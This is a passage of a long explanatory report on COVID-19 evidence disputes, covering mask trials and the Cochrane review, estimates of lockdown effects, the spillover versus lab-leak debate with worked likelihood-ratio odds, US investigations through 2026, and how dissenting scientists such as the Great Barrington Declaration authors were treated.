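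The researchers asked about symptoms over about two months and took blood from the roughly 40 per cent of people with symptoms who agreed to a test. The share of adults with both symptoms and antibodies was 9 per cent lower in the mask villages, with a confidence interval from an 18 per cent reduction to no difference. The reduction was 11 per cent in villages that received surgical masks. It was 6 per cent in villages that received cloth masks, but the data there were consistent with anything from a useful benefit to a small harm. Among people aged 60 and over in surgical-mask villages, the reduction was 35 per cent, or 30 per cent if the researchers estimated the missing blood results instead of leaving those people out.

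Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, found only 20 fewer confirmed symptomatic cases in the mask villages than in the comparison villages (1,086 against 1,106). The rates differed because staff had enrolled 170,497 people in the mask villages and 156,938 in the comparison villages. The staff knew which villages were getting masks. They found more households at home in those villages, and families there may have been keener to join a study that offered free masks.

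If the extra people in the mask villages were unusually healthy, or unlikely to report symptoms, they would have lowered the infection rate there even if masks had no effect. This could explain some of the result, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of it. At the comparison villages' rate, the roughly 13,600 extra people would have had about 96 cases. To account for the whole difference, they would have needed to have almost none, which Chikina and colleagues accept may be unlikely.

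Their other objections are harder to answer. The researchers tested only people who reported symptoms, and villagers who had accepted masks may have reported theirs differently. When Chikina and colleagues compared the paired villages with a simpler statistical test, they found that a difference in infection rates this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. A similar test by the original researchers gives about one time in seven, counting differences in either direction. The trial is moderate evidence that promoting surgical masks helps.

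### Advising masks and wearing them

A 9 per cent reduction sounds like a verdict on masks, but it measures a programme that raised mask use from 13 to 42 per cent. Most people in the mask villages still had bare faces. Let *r* be the share by which wearing a mask cuts the wearer's risk, *u* the share of people wearing masks in the comparison villages, and *v* the share in the treated villages. If masks protect only the wearer, then:

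Risk ratio = (1 − *rv*)/(1 − *ru*)

In the Bangladesh trial, about 42 per cent of people wore masks properly in the villages where masks were promoted, compared with 13 per cent in the other villages. If masks cut the wearer's risk by 30 per cent, the risk in the first group relative to the second would be (1 − 0.3 × 0.42)/(1 − 0.3 × 0.13), which is 0.874/0.961, or about 0.91. This matches the 9 per cent reduction found in the trial. Abaluck and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that masks can prevent only 10 per cent of cases.

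The formula can also be used to estimate *r* from the trial's result. The trial's interval of 0.82 to 1.00 is consistent with any value of *r* from zero to about 57 per cent, a wide range for a study of more than 300,000 people. If masks also stop wearers from infecting others, some of the 9 per cent reduction comes from that, and *r* is lower than 30 per cent. But the benefit of everyone wearing a mask would then be larger than *r* suggests.

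Other trials had an even smaller difference in mask wearing between their groups. *Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness* describes a trial in Guinea-Bissau in which 92 per cent of people in both groups said by telephone that they wore a mask whenever they left home. Observers saw about 40 per cent wearing one, and the programme had raised mask wearing by only 3 percentage points. If masks cut risk by 30 per cent, that difference would give an expected risk ratio of about 0.99, which almost no trial could distinguish from 1. *Facemask against viral respiratory infections among Hajj pilgrims* describes a trial of 7,687 pilgrims in which 25 per cent of those offered masks wore them daily, compared with 14 per cent of the others. In *Cluster randomised controlled trial to examine medical mask use as source control*, MacIntyre, Zhang and colleagues (2016)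 asked sick patients in Beijing to wear masks, but 43 of the 122 patients in the comparison group also wore them.

Leaks and inconsistent use explain much of the apparent conflict between the mask trials and laboratory studies. The masks in the Danish trial were made of material that filters 98 per cent of particles, but air leaks around the edges of a loose mask, and people take masks off to eat and at home. Hong Kong had repeated outbreaks although almost everyone had worn masks since January 2020. *Face masks and COVID-19* reports that most of the city's large clusters were in places where people go without masks, such as restaurants, bars and dormitories. Laboratory studies show how well a mask works when worn properly, but a health ministry needs to know what happens after it asks people to wear one.

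### The Norwegian trial of 2023

Norwegian researchers randomised about 4,600 adults between February and April 2023, asking half to wear surgical masks in public places such as shops and buses for two weeks. According to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*, 9 per cent of the mask group then reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, about a quarter fewer than the 12 per cent in the other group. *Personal protective effect of wearing surgical face masks in public spaces* (Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues, 2024) puts the difference at 3.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

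Bias could still explain some of the apparent benefit. Participants knew whether they were wearing masks and reported their own symptoms, so people who expected masks to help may have ignored a slight cough. About a fifth of one group and a seventh of the other dropped out. BMJ Group (2024) notes that masks may also have led people to avoid crowds or stand further from others. The institute said the trial confirmed that masks protect against infection, but the trial had measured symptoms. For self-reported COVID-19, the odds ratio was 1.07, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.98, so masks could have reduced the odds by about 40 per cent or nearly doubled them.

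### The Cochrane review and its editor

Cochrane is an international organisation known for systematic reviews, which collect all the studies that meet set criteria. An early pandemic version of its review of masks and handwashing kept only 14 trials on masks, of which one concerned the general public and none concerned COVID-19. Greenhalgh objected to this in *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*. According to the NHS's *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, the version published later in 2020 said that nobody could draw firm conclusions from it or apply them to the pandemic.

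The 2023 edition, led by Tom Jefferson, included the Danish and Bangladeshi trials. *A Systematic Review of the Physical Measures to Reduce the Spread* (2023), a blog post about that edition, gives the main figures. The risk ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.84 to 1.09) for surgical masks compared with no masks, and 0.70 (interval 0.45 to 1.10) for N95 respirators compared with surgical masks. The blogger concluded that N95s "are not much better" than surgical masks. But the best estimate was a 30 per cent lower risk with N95s, and the interval includes a reduction of more than half.

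Many commentators made the same mistake about masks in general. Jefferson himself said in an interview that there was no evidence that masks made any difference. In Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (March 2023), Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called the claim that the review shows "masks don't work" inaccurate and misleading. The review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of respiratory viruses, she wrote, and the results were inconclusive. It could not determine whether wearing one reduces a person's risk. She apologised for unclear wording in the summary and said she was seeking changes to it.

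In June 2024 Cochrane announced that it no longer wanted the changes its editor had sought to the mask review, because they would not affect the scientific integrity of the text. Supporters of Tom Jefferson, who led the review, can reasonably say that it had been accurate all along and that the editor had reacted to the press. They also have a point about policy. A ministry can only promote or require masks, so it needs to know the effect of promoting them. But "masks don't work" was still an incorrect reading of the review after Cochrane's reversal.

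The Royal Society's mask review appears to reach the opposite conclusion, mainly because it included more studies. Only four of its 75 studies were trials. Of 45 comparisons of mask-wearing, 39 found that masks reduced infection. But almost all the studies had a critical risk of bias in at least one respect, and agreement among them does not remove that risk. If cautious people both wear masks and avoid parties, for example, all 39 studies can share the same error.

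The review also plotted the Bangladeshi trial with an odds ratio of 0.88 and a very narrow interval of 0.85 to 0.90. The counts behind that figure are close to the trial's counts of people with symptoms, not its counts of confirmed infections. The interval is also what results from treating each villager as separately randomised, although the trial randomised whole villages, and this makes the evidence look more certain than it is.

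### What a careful official could have said about masks

The evidence at each date would have supported roughly these statements:

- **February 2020.** Nobody has tested whether masks protect healthy people from this virus in public. They might help a little. Please leave medical masks for hospitals, and wear a scarf if you like.
- **April 2020.** People who feel well can spread the virus, and a face covering probably catches some of what they breathe out. We recommend one because it is cheap, and no trial has yet shown that it works.
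- **November 2020.** If few people around you wear masks, a surgical mask probably doesn't halve your own risk. It may reduce it by less. The Danish trial did not test whether your mask protects other people.
- **January 2022.** In Bangladesh, promoting masks seems to have cut symptomatic infections by about a tenth, when fewer than half of people wore them. The evidence is better for surgical masks than for cloth ones.
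- **Early 2023.** Trials of promoting masks, taken together, are inconclusive. They don't show that masks fail, or that they work well.
- **July 2024.** Wearing a surgical mask in crowded places probably lowers your chance of a respiratory illness, perhaps by a quarter. For COVID-19 itself the Norwegian trial is too small to say.

The statements change less than the official advice did, and someone who had heard the first would not have seen the second as a reversal. Officials went beyond the evidence in both directions. Jerome Adams first called masks "NOT effective", and in September 2020 Robert Redfield told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine would. The large vaccine trials had no results yet, and no trial has supported that much confidence in masks.

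### Why estimates of lockdowns differ

The estimate of three million lives came from Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London, who published it in *Nature* in June 2020. They worked backwards from deaths in eleven countries to estimate daily infections, and from those the changes in R, the number of people each case infects. Up to 4 May, there were about 3.1 million fewer deaths than their model predicted if R had stayed at its starting value. In the model, lockdown accounted for most of the fall in R.

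The strongest point in "Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" (*Nature*, 2020) is that immunity could not explain why infections fell. The paper estimated that only about 4 per cent of people in the eleven countries it studied had caught the virus, so something must have reduced contact. But its comparison assumes that nobody would have changed their behaviour without government measures, even with hospitals filling up. Its model also let the reproduction number, R, change only on the dates when governments acted. Swedish researchers replied in *Nature* that the measures had come too close together for the data to separate their effects. In Sweden, one of the eleven countries, R fell without a stay-at-home order.

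The 3 per cent figure, which the UnHerd commentator used against the UK inquiry, comes from a meta-analysis by three economists, Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, who combined the results of first-wave studies into one estimate. They left out models like Flaxman's and kept studies that compared places with stricter and looser rules. They also counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, even if a country had only closed its bars. Their main estimate was that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States cut COVID-19 deaths by 3.2 per cent compared with relying on voluntary advice. The studies of particular measures gave a higher figure, about 11 per cent.

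Studies that compare real places avoid Flaxman's hypothetical scenario in which nobody reacts to the epidemic. But worse outbreaks often led to stricter rules, which biases these comparisons, and a meta-analysis of many studies with this bias may give a precise but wrong average.

| Review or model | What it measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues | All measures in 11 European countries to early May 2020 | No change in behaviour | About 3.1 million deaths averted |
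| Herby, Jonung and Hanke | Compulsory measures in spring 2020 | Voluntary advice | Deaths about 3 per cent lower |
| Royal Society | Nine kinds of social distancing measure | Differs from study to study | Substantially less transmission, no single figure |

All of these estimates could describe the same epidemic. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would die if nobody changed their behaviour. Frightened people stay at home voluntarily, which reduces the deaths to 400. Official advice and a ban on large events reduce them to 250, and a stay-at-home order reduces them to 200. Deaths are then 80 per cent lower than if nobody had reacted, but the order itself reduced them by only 20 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a minister deciding whether to add the order needs the second.

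The Royal Society's review included far more studies, among them 151 on stay-at-home orders, and most measured transmission instead of deaths. The review found that stricter measures usually went with larger reductions, and that flu, which also spreads through close contact, fell too. Phone data showed that people moved about much less under the rules. These patterns make it hard to believe that lockdowns had almost no effect on transmission. They are weaker evidence about how much compulsion added, because fear and advice also keep people at home.

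The review lists these limits and leaves out economic and social harms. The Royal Society's press release for it, *Packages of non-pharmaceutical interventions with complementary effects unequivocally reduced COVID-19 infections* (2023), was less careful, since the review concluded that strict packages of measures had reduced transmission "in some countries". The places it studied in detail, Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea, had kept infections low, and South Korea had done so without an early lockdown. The review cautions that other countries could not simply copy them.

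No government was going to assign lockdowns to towns at random in March 2020. The Royal Society says there were few trials of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) because leaders needed to act at once, they introduced many measures together, and researchers did not have trial plans ready, as they did for drugs. Governments could still have tested individual rules later. Between April and July 2021, after England had been telling contacts of infected people to stay at home for about a year, researchers there randomly assigned contacts either to isolate at home or to take a test every day. Daily testing was at least as good as isolation at preventing further spread.

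## The dispute over where the virus came from

Scientists have two main explanations for how people first caught SARS-CoV-2. In a natural spillover, someone outside of research work caught it from an animal, most likely one that had caught it from bats. In a lab leak, someone caught it through a research-related accident. A lab leak does not require an engineered virus, because a researcher could have caught a natural one while sampling bats in a cave or handling the samples.

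People arguing about the origin often mix up three questions: where the virus came from, what the evidence of early 2020 supported, and whether scientists closed the question too soon. The first remains unsettled, but the other two have clearer answers that don't depend on it. A scientist who dismissed a lab leak in March 2020 may have been right about the virus and still have had too little evidence to say so. Likewise, proof that an official hid emails would not show that a laboratory caused the pandemic.

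### How scientists closed the question

The Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, is in the city where the outbreak began. By the end of January 2020 people were speculating online that the virus had escaped from the institute or was a weapon. On 19 February *The Lancet* published a letter by 27 scientists in support of their Chinese colleagues. They condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin", without distinguishing between a weapon, an engineered virus and the accidental release of a natural one. Stanley Perlman, who signed it, later said that the letter was mainly about claims that the virus was engineered.

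Peter Daszak, who drafted the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed part of a US government grant to the Wuhan institute. The signatories declared no competing interests. Emails that campaigners later obtained show that Daszak did not want readers to trace the letter to any one organisation. In June 2021 the journal published a fuller statement of his interests. That December its editor, Richard Horton, told British MPs that Daszak should have declared them from the start. If Daszak had disclosed his link to the institute, readers could have considered both his motive to clear it and the fact that he had some knowledge of its work.

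On 17 March *Nature Medicine* published "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", in which five scientists led by Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research examined the genome for signs of engineering. The part of the virus's spike that binds to human cells worked well, but earlier computer analyses would have rated it a poor design, so they thought an engineer was unlikely to have chosen it. Researchers had also found a nearly identical version of this part in coronaviruses from pangolins. The spike also has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch that a human enzyme cuts, which helps the virus enter cells. None of the virus's closest known relatives had this site, but some more distant coronaviruses did.

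Andersen and his co-authors concluded that the virus was not "a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus". They also wrote that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible, a statement that was not in the draft they had posted online in February. Their evidence against deliberate design was good. It was much weaker against a laboratory accident involving an unpublished natural virus, because such a virus would show no signs of genetic engineering. They conceded that it was impossible at the time to prove or disprove the other theories. Fauci cited their work at a White House briefing in April, and many journalists treated the matter as settled.

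### The authors' private doubts

Andersen had thought differently a few weeks earlier. On 31 January he emailed Fauci that some features of the virus might "look engineered", and the next day he joined a conference call with Fauci and other senior scientists. In early February he wrote to his co-authors that a lab escape was "so friggin' likely" because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this type of work. The email to Fauci became public through a records request in June 2021, and House Republicans released the co-authors' messages to one another in 2023.

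Republicans allege that Fauci used the call to steer the authors into a cover-up, which Fauci and the authors deny. Andersen says he changed his mind because of the evidence. In the following days, he and his colleagues studied the pangolin viruses and the furin sites in other coronaviruses, and found natural counterparts to features that had looked strange. Scientists are supposed to test their first suspicions this way. Neergaard and Swenson (2026), in *RFK says he found Fauci’s diary in government archives*, report that a Republican-led House subcommittee examined the question in 2024 and found no evidence linking Fauci to wrongdoing.

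Other messages are harder to explain. Andrew Rambaut, who co-wrote the paper, worried about the uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested that they should be content to attribute the virus to natural processes, since they could not tell natural evolution from a laboratory escape. Andersen agreed, though he said he hated politics entering science. In April, a month after the paper came out, he wrote that he still could not fully rule out that someone had grown the virus in a laboratory culture.

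The authors therefore seem to have sincerely changed their minds about whether the virus was engineered, but to have sounded more certain in public than they were in private that it did not come from a lab accident. The evidence in March 2020 showed no sign of engineering in the genome and suggested that the virus probably came from an animal, as most new human viruses do, but it could not rule out an accident with a natural virus.

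### The reopening in 2021

After visiting Wuhan, a joint team from the WHO and China reported in March 2021 that a laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely". Tedros, the WHO's director-general, said the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough. On 14 May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that accidental release and spillover from animals both "remain viable". They had no new evidence for a leak, but objected that the team had not given the two theories balanced consideration. They noted that only 4 of the 313 pages in the report and its annexes dealt with a laboratory accident. On 26 May President Biden gave the US intelligence agencies 90 days to review the question, and Facebook stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made.

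Some scientists then moved toward the lab-leak explanation and others toward spillover. That June, Charles Calisher, the first name on the *Lancet* letter, said there was too much coincidence to ignore the possibility of a lab leak. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who had signed the *Science* letter, later produced some of the best-known evidence for spillover.

The scientists who united in 2020 to reject a lab origin had reasons to do so. Some of the most prominent claims were that the virus was a bioweapon, and its genome was evidence against that. Chinese researchers faced threats, and scientists elsewhere needed their cooperation. But it was wrong to accuse colleagues who suspected an accident of promoting a conspiracy theory, and some of those colleagues kept quiet for fear of losing grants. Even if the virus came from an animal, scientists treated the question as settled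 too soon, because the best evidence for an animal origin appeared two years after the *Lancet* letter.

### The evidence for a natural spillover

The Huanan market in Wuhan sold live wild mammals, including raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus and pass it on. In 2022 Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 of the 174 people known to have fallen ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. In NPR's *Animal spillover?*, Worobey said that if the virus had come from a laboratory, the chance of the first cluster appearing at the market was "1 in 10,000".

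Critics reply that doctors found cases around the market partly because they looked there, and for a time officials used contact with the market as one criterion for identifying cases. The market could also have amplified an outbreak that had started elsewhere. Worobey and colleagues answer that a search biased towards people who had visited the market would not explain why patients who had not visited it lived so close to it. Critics can respond that doctors may have searched the neighbourhood too. Outsiders cannot settle this without China's full records of the first patients.

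The early viruses also fell into two lineages, A and B, which differ at two positions in the genome. Investigators found traces of both at the market. In 2022 Jonathan Pekar and colleagues simulated outbreaks and concluded that a single infection would rarely produce this pattern, so the virus had probably jumped to humans at least twice. A market with several infected animals could easily cause two jumps, while two laboratory leaks of almost the same virus would be a strange coincidence. Pekar's team later corrected errors in their code, and the ratio in favour of two jumps over one fell from about 60 to about 4, which is moderate evidence.

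Chinese officials closed the market on 1 January 2020 and swabbed its stalls. In a 2024 study in *Cell*, Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues, including Worobey, reanalysed the genetic data from the swabs. They found material from raccoon dogs and other susceptible wildlife in the same part of the market as the virus, and at one stall they found both on the same swabs. An infected trader could have left that virus, so the swabs do not show that any animal was infected. Jesse Bloom, a virologist who helped to organise the *Science* letter, had found in 2023 that swabs rich in raccoon dog material contained almost no virus, and that the virus correlated more closely with material from fish, which can't catch it. Crits-Christoph and his colleagues reply that infected people had spread the virus around the building by the time of the swabbing, so such correlations provide little evidence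 of where it started.

### The evidence for a lab leak

The closest known relatives of the virus live in bats in southern China and Laos, many hundreds of kilometres from Wuhan. The outbreak began in the city that houses the Wuhan Institute of Virology, known for its coronavirus research, which looks suspicious. But traders carry animals long distances, and the SARS outbreak of 2002 began in Guangdong, also far from the caves where researchers later found that virus's nearest relatives. The institute is also some kilometres from the Huanan market. Supporters of a lab leak point out that the city's disease control centre moved its laboratory to a site a few hundred metres from the market in early December 2019, but nobody has shown that the laboratory held the virus.

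The Wuhan institute's research is the strongest part of the case for a laboratory origin. The institute had collected a bat virus called RaTG13, whose genome is about 96 per cent identical to that of SARS-CoV-2. The two still differ at some 1,200 of roughly 30,000 letters, far too many for RaTG13 to be the direct ancestor. A 2018 proposal is more suggestive. In it, EcoHealth Alliance, the Wuhan institute and American partners asked a US defence research agency for money, partly to insert cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. SARS-CoV-2 remains the only known virus in its subgenus with a furin cleavage site.

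The agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has produced evidence that the work went ahead anyway. Furin sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses, and many virologists think an engineer would have chosen a more efficient one. Proponents of a laboratory origin answer that laboratories often begin work before they win a grant, and that they would not expect researchers to publish work that had caused a disaster.

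Republicans accuse Fauci of lying when he denied that his institute had paid for "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, meaning experiments that enhance a virus. Neergaard and Swenson explain that the term has a broad definition and a narrower one, limited to especially risky work on potential pandemic viruses. Fauci says he was using the narrower one. He also says the bat viruses in the American-funded experiments could not have turned into the pandemic virus, which could be true even if he was wrong to use the narrow definition.

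Nobody has found an infected animal, as Worobey acknowledges. With SARS, researchers found infected civets in a market within months. But not finding one means little unless somebody searched well, and Chinese authorities seem to have removed the live mammals from the market before anyone tested them.

Finally, China has withheld records. The institute took its database of viruses offline in September 2019, and the government has not let outsiders inspect its laboratory notes. The government has been secretive about the market too. According to the joint WHO–China report, nobody had verified sales of live mammals there around 2019, yet a survey published three months later counted more than 47,000 live wild animals on sale in Wuhan's markets between 2017 and 2019. A government afraid of blame for either origin might have acted the same way, so its secrecy is weak evidence for either.

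### Why the same evidence gives different odds

Informed people can accept nearly all these facts and still disagree by a factor of thousands. A standard way to see why is to start with prior odds, which are how likely each explanation seemed before considering the details. One then multiplies by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

Final odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Each ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence after a spillover, divided by the probability of seeing it after a lab leak. A ratio above 1 favours spillover and a ratio below 1 favours a leak.

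Most new epidemics come from animals, although the flu pandemic of 1977 probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Suppose, then, that the prior odds are 20 to 1 for spillover over a laboratory leak. If a spillover has a 2 per cent chance of starting in Wuhan and a leak of such a virus has a 40 per cent chance, the outbreak's location is 20 times as likely under a leak, which makes the odds even.

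The market cluster matters much more. Worobey's 1 in 10,000 is the chance of that cluster if the virus leaked from a lab, not the chance that it leaked. To judge how strongly the cluster favors a spillover, one also needs its chance after a spillover. If that is 1 in 10, because the virus might have first infected people on a farm instead, the cluster is 1,000 times as likely after a spillover as after a leak. Someone who thinks doctors mostly found cases where they looked might put the chance after a leak at 1 in 50, which makes the cluster only 5 times as likely after a spillover.

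The table follows two analysts with invented but defensible numbers.

| | Trusts the early case data | Doubts the early case data |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, spillover to leak | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Outbreak began in Wuhan | × 1/20 | × 1/20 |
| Furin site and the 2018 proposal | × 1/2 | × 1/20 |
| First known cases around the market | × 1,000 | × 5 |
| No infected animal found | × 1/2 | × 1/4 |
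| Final odds | 250 to 1 for spillover | 16 to 1 for a leak |

The analysts' final odds differ by a factor of 4,000, and their disagreement about the market accounts for a factor of 200. The more confident analyst is too sure of her estimate, because she doesn't allow for the chance that her opponent is right about the case data. If she puts that chance at 1 in 10, the probability of the cluster after a leak becomes 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.0021. Her ratio for the market then drops from 1,000 to about 48, and her final odds from 250:1 to about 12:1. Multiplying ratios can also count the same evidence twice. For instance, the evidence from the two lineages partly overlaps with the evidence from the market.

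Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a company that does calculations of this kind. It had concluded that a lab leak was the most likely origin, and Wilf offered to stake $100,000 on a debate. Peter Miller, an amateur researcher, accepted. They argued over three video sessions before two judges they had both agreed on, one trained in microbiology and the other in applied mathematics.

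Much of the debate was about the market. Wilf argued that a crowded market was a natural place for a leaked virus to be noticed, and pointed to later outbreaks in China that were detected at food markets. Miller replied that Wuhan had thousands of places where a first cluster might have appeared, and that very few of them sold wild mammals. In February 2024 both judges ruled for spillover. Wilf blamed the debate's format and did not change his conclusion.

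The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a long account of the debate, compared six estimates by the participants and others. The estimates differed by more than twenty powers of ten, though Miller's figures account for much of that range. Each calculation depends on so many judgments that the result is mainly useful for finding where people disagree. The verdict is some evidence that the case for spillover holds up well under hostile questioning, but there were only two judges.

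### What experts and intelligence agencies concluded

In early 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts from 47 countries. On average they put the chance of a natural spillover at 77 per cent and of a research accident at 21 per cent. About one in five put the chance of an origin other than spillover at 50 per cent or more. Sceptics say that virologists have an interest in clearing their own field, which is a fair reason to discount the average somewhat.

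In June 2025, the WHO's 27-member advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. It said it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a lab leak, and that the origin would "remain inconclusive" until it or others got more data. Tedros said all hypotheses must remain under consideration.

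US intelligence agencies are more divided than the scientists. The most recent account of their views is a memo of 17 January 2025. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the agencies, released it in response to a lawsuit by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which described it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. A later release revealed more of the text, and Hart, a commentator who favours the lab theory, quotes lines from it giving the CIA's confidence level.

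| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Lab leak | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Lab leak | Low |
| CIA | Lab leak | Low |
| Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural spillover | Low in 2021; not clear since |

An agency reports low confidence when its evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory" (Fortune, 2025). The CIA had previously been undecided, and news reports at the time said new intelligence had not caused its change of position. It still calls both a leak and spillover plausible. The three low- or moderate-confidence judgments for a leak and five for spillover cannot be counted like votes because the agencies drew on much of the same material.

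The agencies agree more about whether the virus was engineered. In their 2023 report, "almost all" of them judged that it was not, as U.S. Right to Know's *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* notes, although they published no evidence for this. Their judgment does not rule out a laboratory accident with a natural virus. According to an October 2023 memo, also quoted by Hart, information that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would make a real difference.

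### The American investigations of 2026

On 18 June 2026, her last day as director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard released documents that she said exposed a cover-up. She alleged that Fauci had funded dangerous research in Wuhan, steered intelligence agencies towards a natural origin through experts he had picked, and lied to Congress in 2024. When asked then whether he had talked to intelligence agencies about viral research, he answered "not to my knowledge about COVID", according to Business Today's *Fauci funded Wuhan research, misled US intelligence on COVID*. Fauci denies misleading anyone, and nobody had independently verified the documents when Çebi Demir (2026) reported on them. An intelligence whistleblower had similarly claimed, in testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee, that officials had "spent years covering up the truth".

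If Fauci did choose the agencies' advisers, the agency opinions that favoured spillover were less independent than they seemed. That would weaken one argument for spillover but would not be evidence for a leak.

In another declassified document, from May 2020, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American national laboratory, listed four conditions that a lab origin would have required, including access to a closely related virus. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know publicised it under the headline *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. The headline fairly suggests that an accident was possible, but that does not mean one happened, and much of the document remains blacked out.

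In July Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, released more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's diary. He said what Fauci wrote privately and what he told the country were "two different stories". On 26 January 2020 Fauci had written that the market "was not the source, it was the amplifier", though he still thought the virus had jumped from an animal somewhere. Associated Press' *Beyond the Covid origins* (2026) points out that he told *USA Today* almost exactly the same thing a few weeks later. Other entries describe scientists wondering about a lab leak, which his 2024 memoir had partly covered. On the virus's origin, the diary does not support Paul's charge. The January entry is also weak evidence against the market as the source, because Fauci was relying on the first reports of early cases, two years before Worobey's maps.

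Fauci appeared before the committee on 29 July and refused to answer more than 100 questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Paul argued that Fauci had nothing to fear because Biden had pardoned him for acts between 2014 and January 2025. Fauci's side replied that the pardon did not cover anything he said at the hearing, and that Paul had publicly promised to see him "behind bars". On 6 August the committee voted 8 to 7, along party lines, to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress, which is a crime (Greene, 2026, *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress*). Two of the seven who voted against did so by proxy, according to CBS News' *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress*. The US attorney's office in Washington decides whether to prosecute. Paul said the vote had nothing to do with Fauci's opinions or policies, and Fauci's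 silence is not evidence about the virus.

On 18 August David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to conspiracy. He admitted using a private Gmail account to shield emails about coronavirus grants from public-records requests, according to Outlook India's *Former Fauci Adviser Pleads Guilty To Concealing Federal COVID Records*. The grant at the centre of the case included money for the Wuhan institute. Morens also admitted that an unnamed co-conspirator had sent him wine, and that he had proposed to earn it by writing a journal commentary in favour of a natural origin. He faced up to five years in prison at a sentencing then set for November. Prosecutors did not charge Fauci, according to NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026).

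This is the most serious proven misconduct in the dispute, and it gives readers good reason to disregard Morens's commentary. It also supports the suspicion that some people who argued for a natural origin were protecting a grant. It doesn't change the evidence about where the first patients lived or what EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute proposed in 2018.

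## How dissenting scientists were treated

In 2020, some researchers who suspected that the virus came from a laboratory accident kept quiet for fear of losing grants. Others with relevant training publicly rejected the position of leading health bodies on the virus's origin, lockdowns or vaccines. Many of these dissenters say that officials, employers and technology companies suppressed them.

People use "suppression" for four different things. Critics may publish reasons why a scientist is wrong. Colleagues or employers may ostracise the scientist, for example by withdrawing an invitation or an editorship. A social media company may show the scientist's posts to fewer people or remove them. Unlike removal, criticism adds to what the public can read. Reduced reach is the hardest to detect, because the company doesn't have to tell the author.

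### The Great Barrington Declaration

On 4 October 2020 three epidemiologists, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, published the Great Barrington Declaration, a one-page statement against lockdowns. They named it after the Massachusetts town where the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, had hosted them. The Great Barrington Declaration called on governments to protect old and vulnerable people while everyone else lived normally and built up immunity through infection.

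Within two weeks of the Great Barrington Declaration, 80 researchers attacked its plan in a letter to *The Lancet*, according to a news digest for pathologists, ASCP's *Open Letter Signed By 80 Researchers Criticizes The Great Barrington Declaration* (2020). The letter, known as the John Snow Memorandum, called the plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". The criticism was harsh, but the signatories gave their reasons in public, where the Declaration's authors could answer them.

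Francis Collins ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, which includes Fauci's institute. On 8 October he privately emailed Fauci that a proposal from "three fringe epidemiologists" seemed to be getting a lot of attention and that he wanted "a quick and devastating published takedown of its premises", according to the text in Heine (2021). AIER, which says it obtained the email through a records request, reports that Fauci replied the same night with a *Wired* article that he said debunked the Declaration.

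The email became public in December 2021, and critics cite it as proof that officials plotted to silence the authors. But in the passage they quote, Collins asks for a published rebuttal and doesn't ask anyone to delete a post or cut a grant. Science-Based Medicine's *the pandemic as spectacle* defends him, arguing that a plan to let the virus infect hundreds of millions of Americans deserved a thorough rebuttal. Collins later stood by the email, according to Townhall, a conservative news site.

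The word "fringe" is harder to defend, because it disparaged three professors at leading universities without addressing their argument. In 2022 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who had criticised lockdowns, compared the main signatories of the Declaration and the memorandum and found many highly cited scientists in both groups. The memorandum's signatories had far more followers on Twitter, which he thought might have made their view look like the consensus. Because Collins headed the NIH, researchers who depended on its grants had a reason to keep quiet if they guessed his opinion, though his email stayed private for more than a year.

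Bhattacharya became director of the NIH, Collins's old job, in 2025. Science-Based Medicine, which is hostile to him, asks whether anyone fired him or cut his research funding over the Great Barrington Declaration. That is a fair challenge to some accounts of his treatment, but a tenured professor can keep his job despite disapproval that would end a junior researcher's career.

### Reduced reach and removal online

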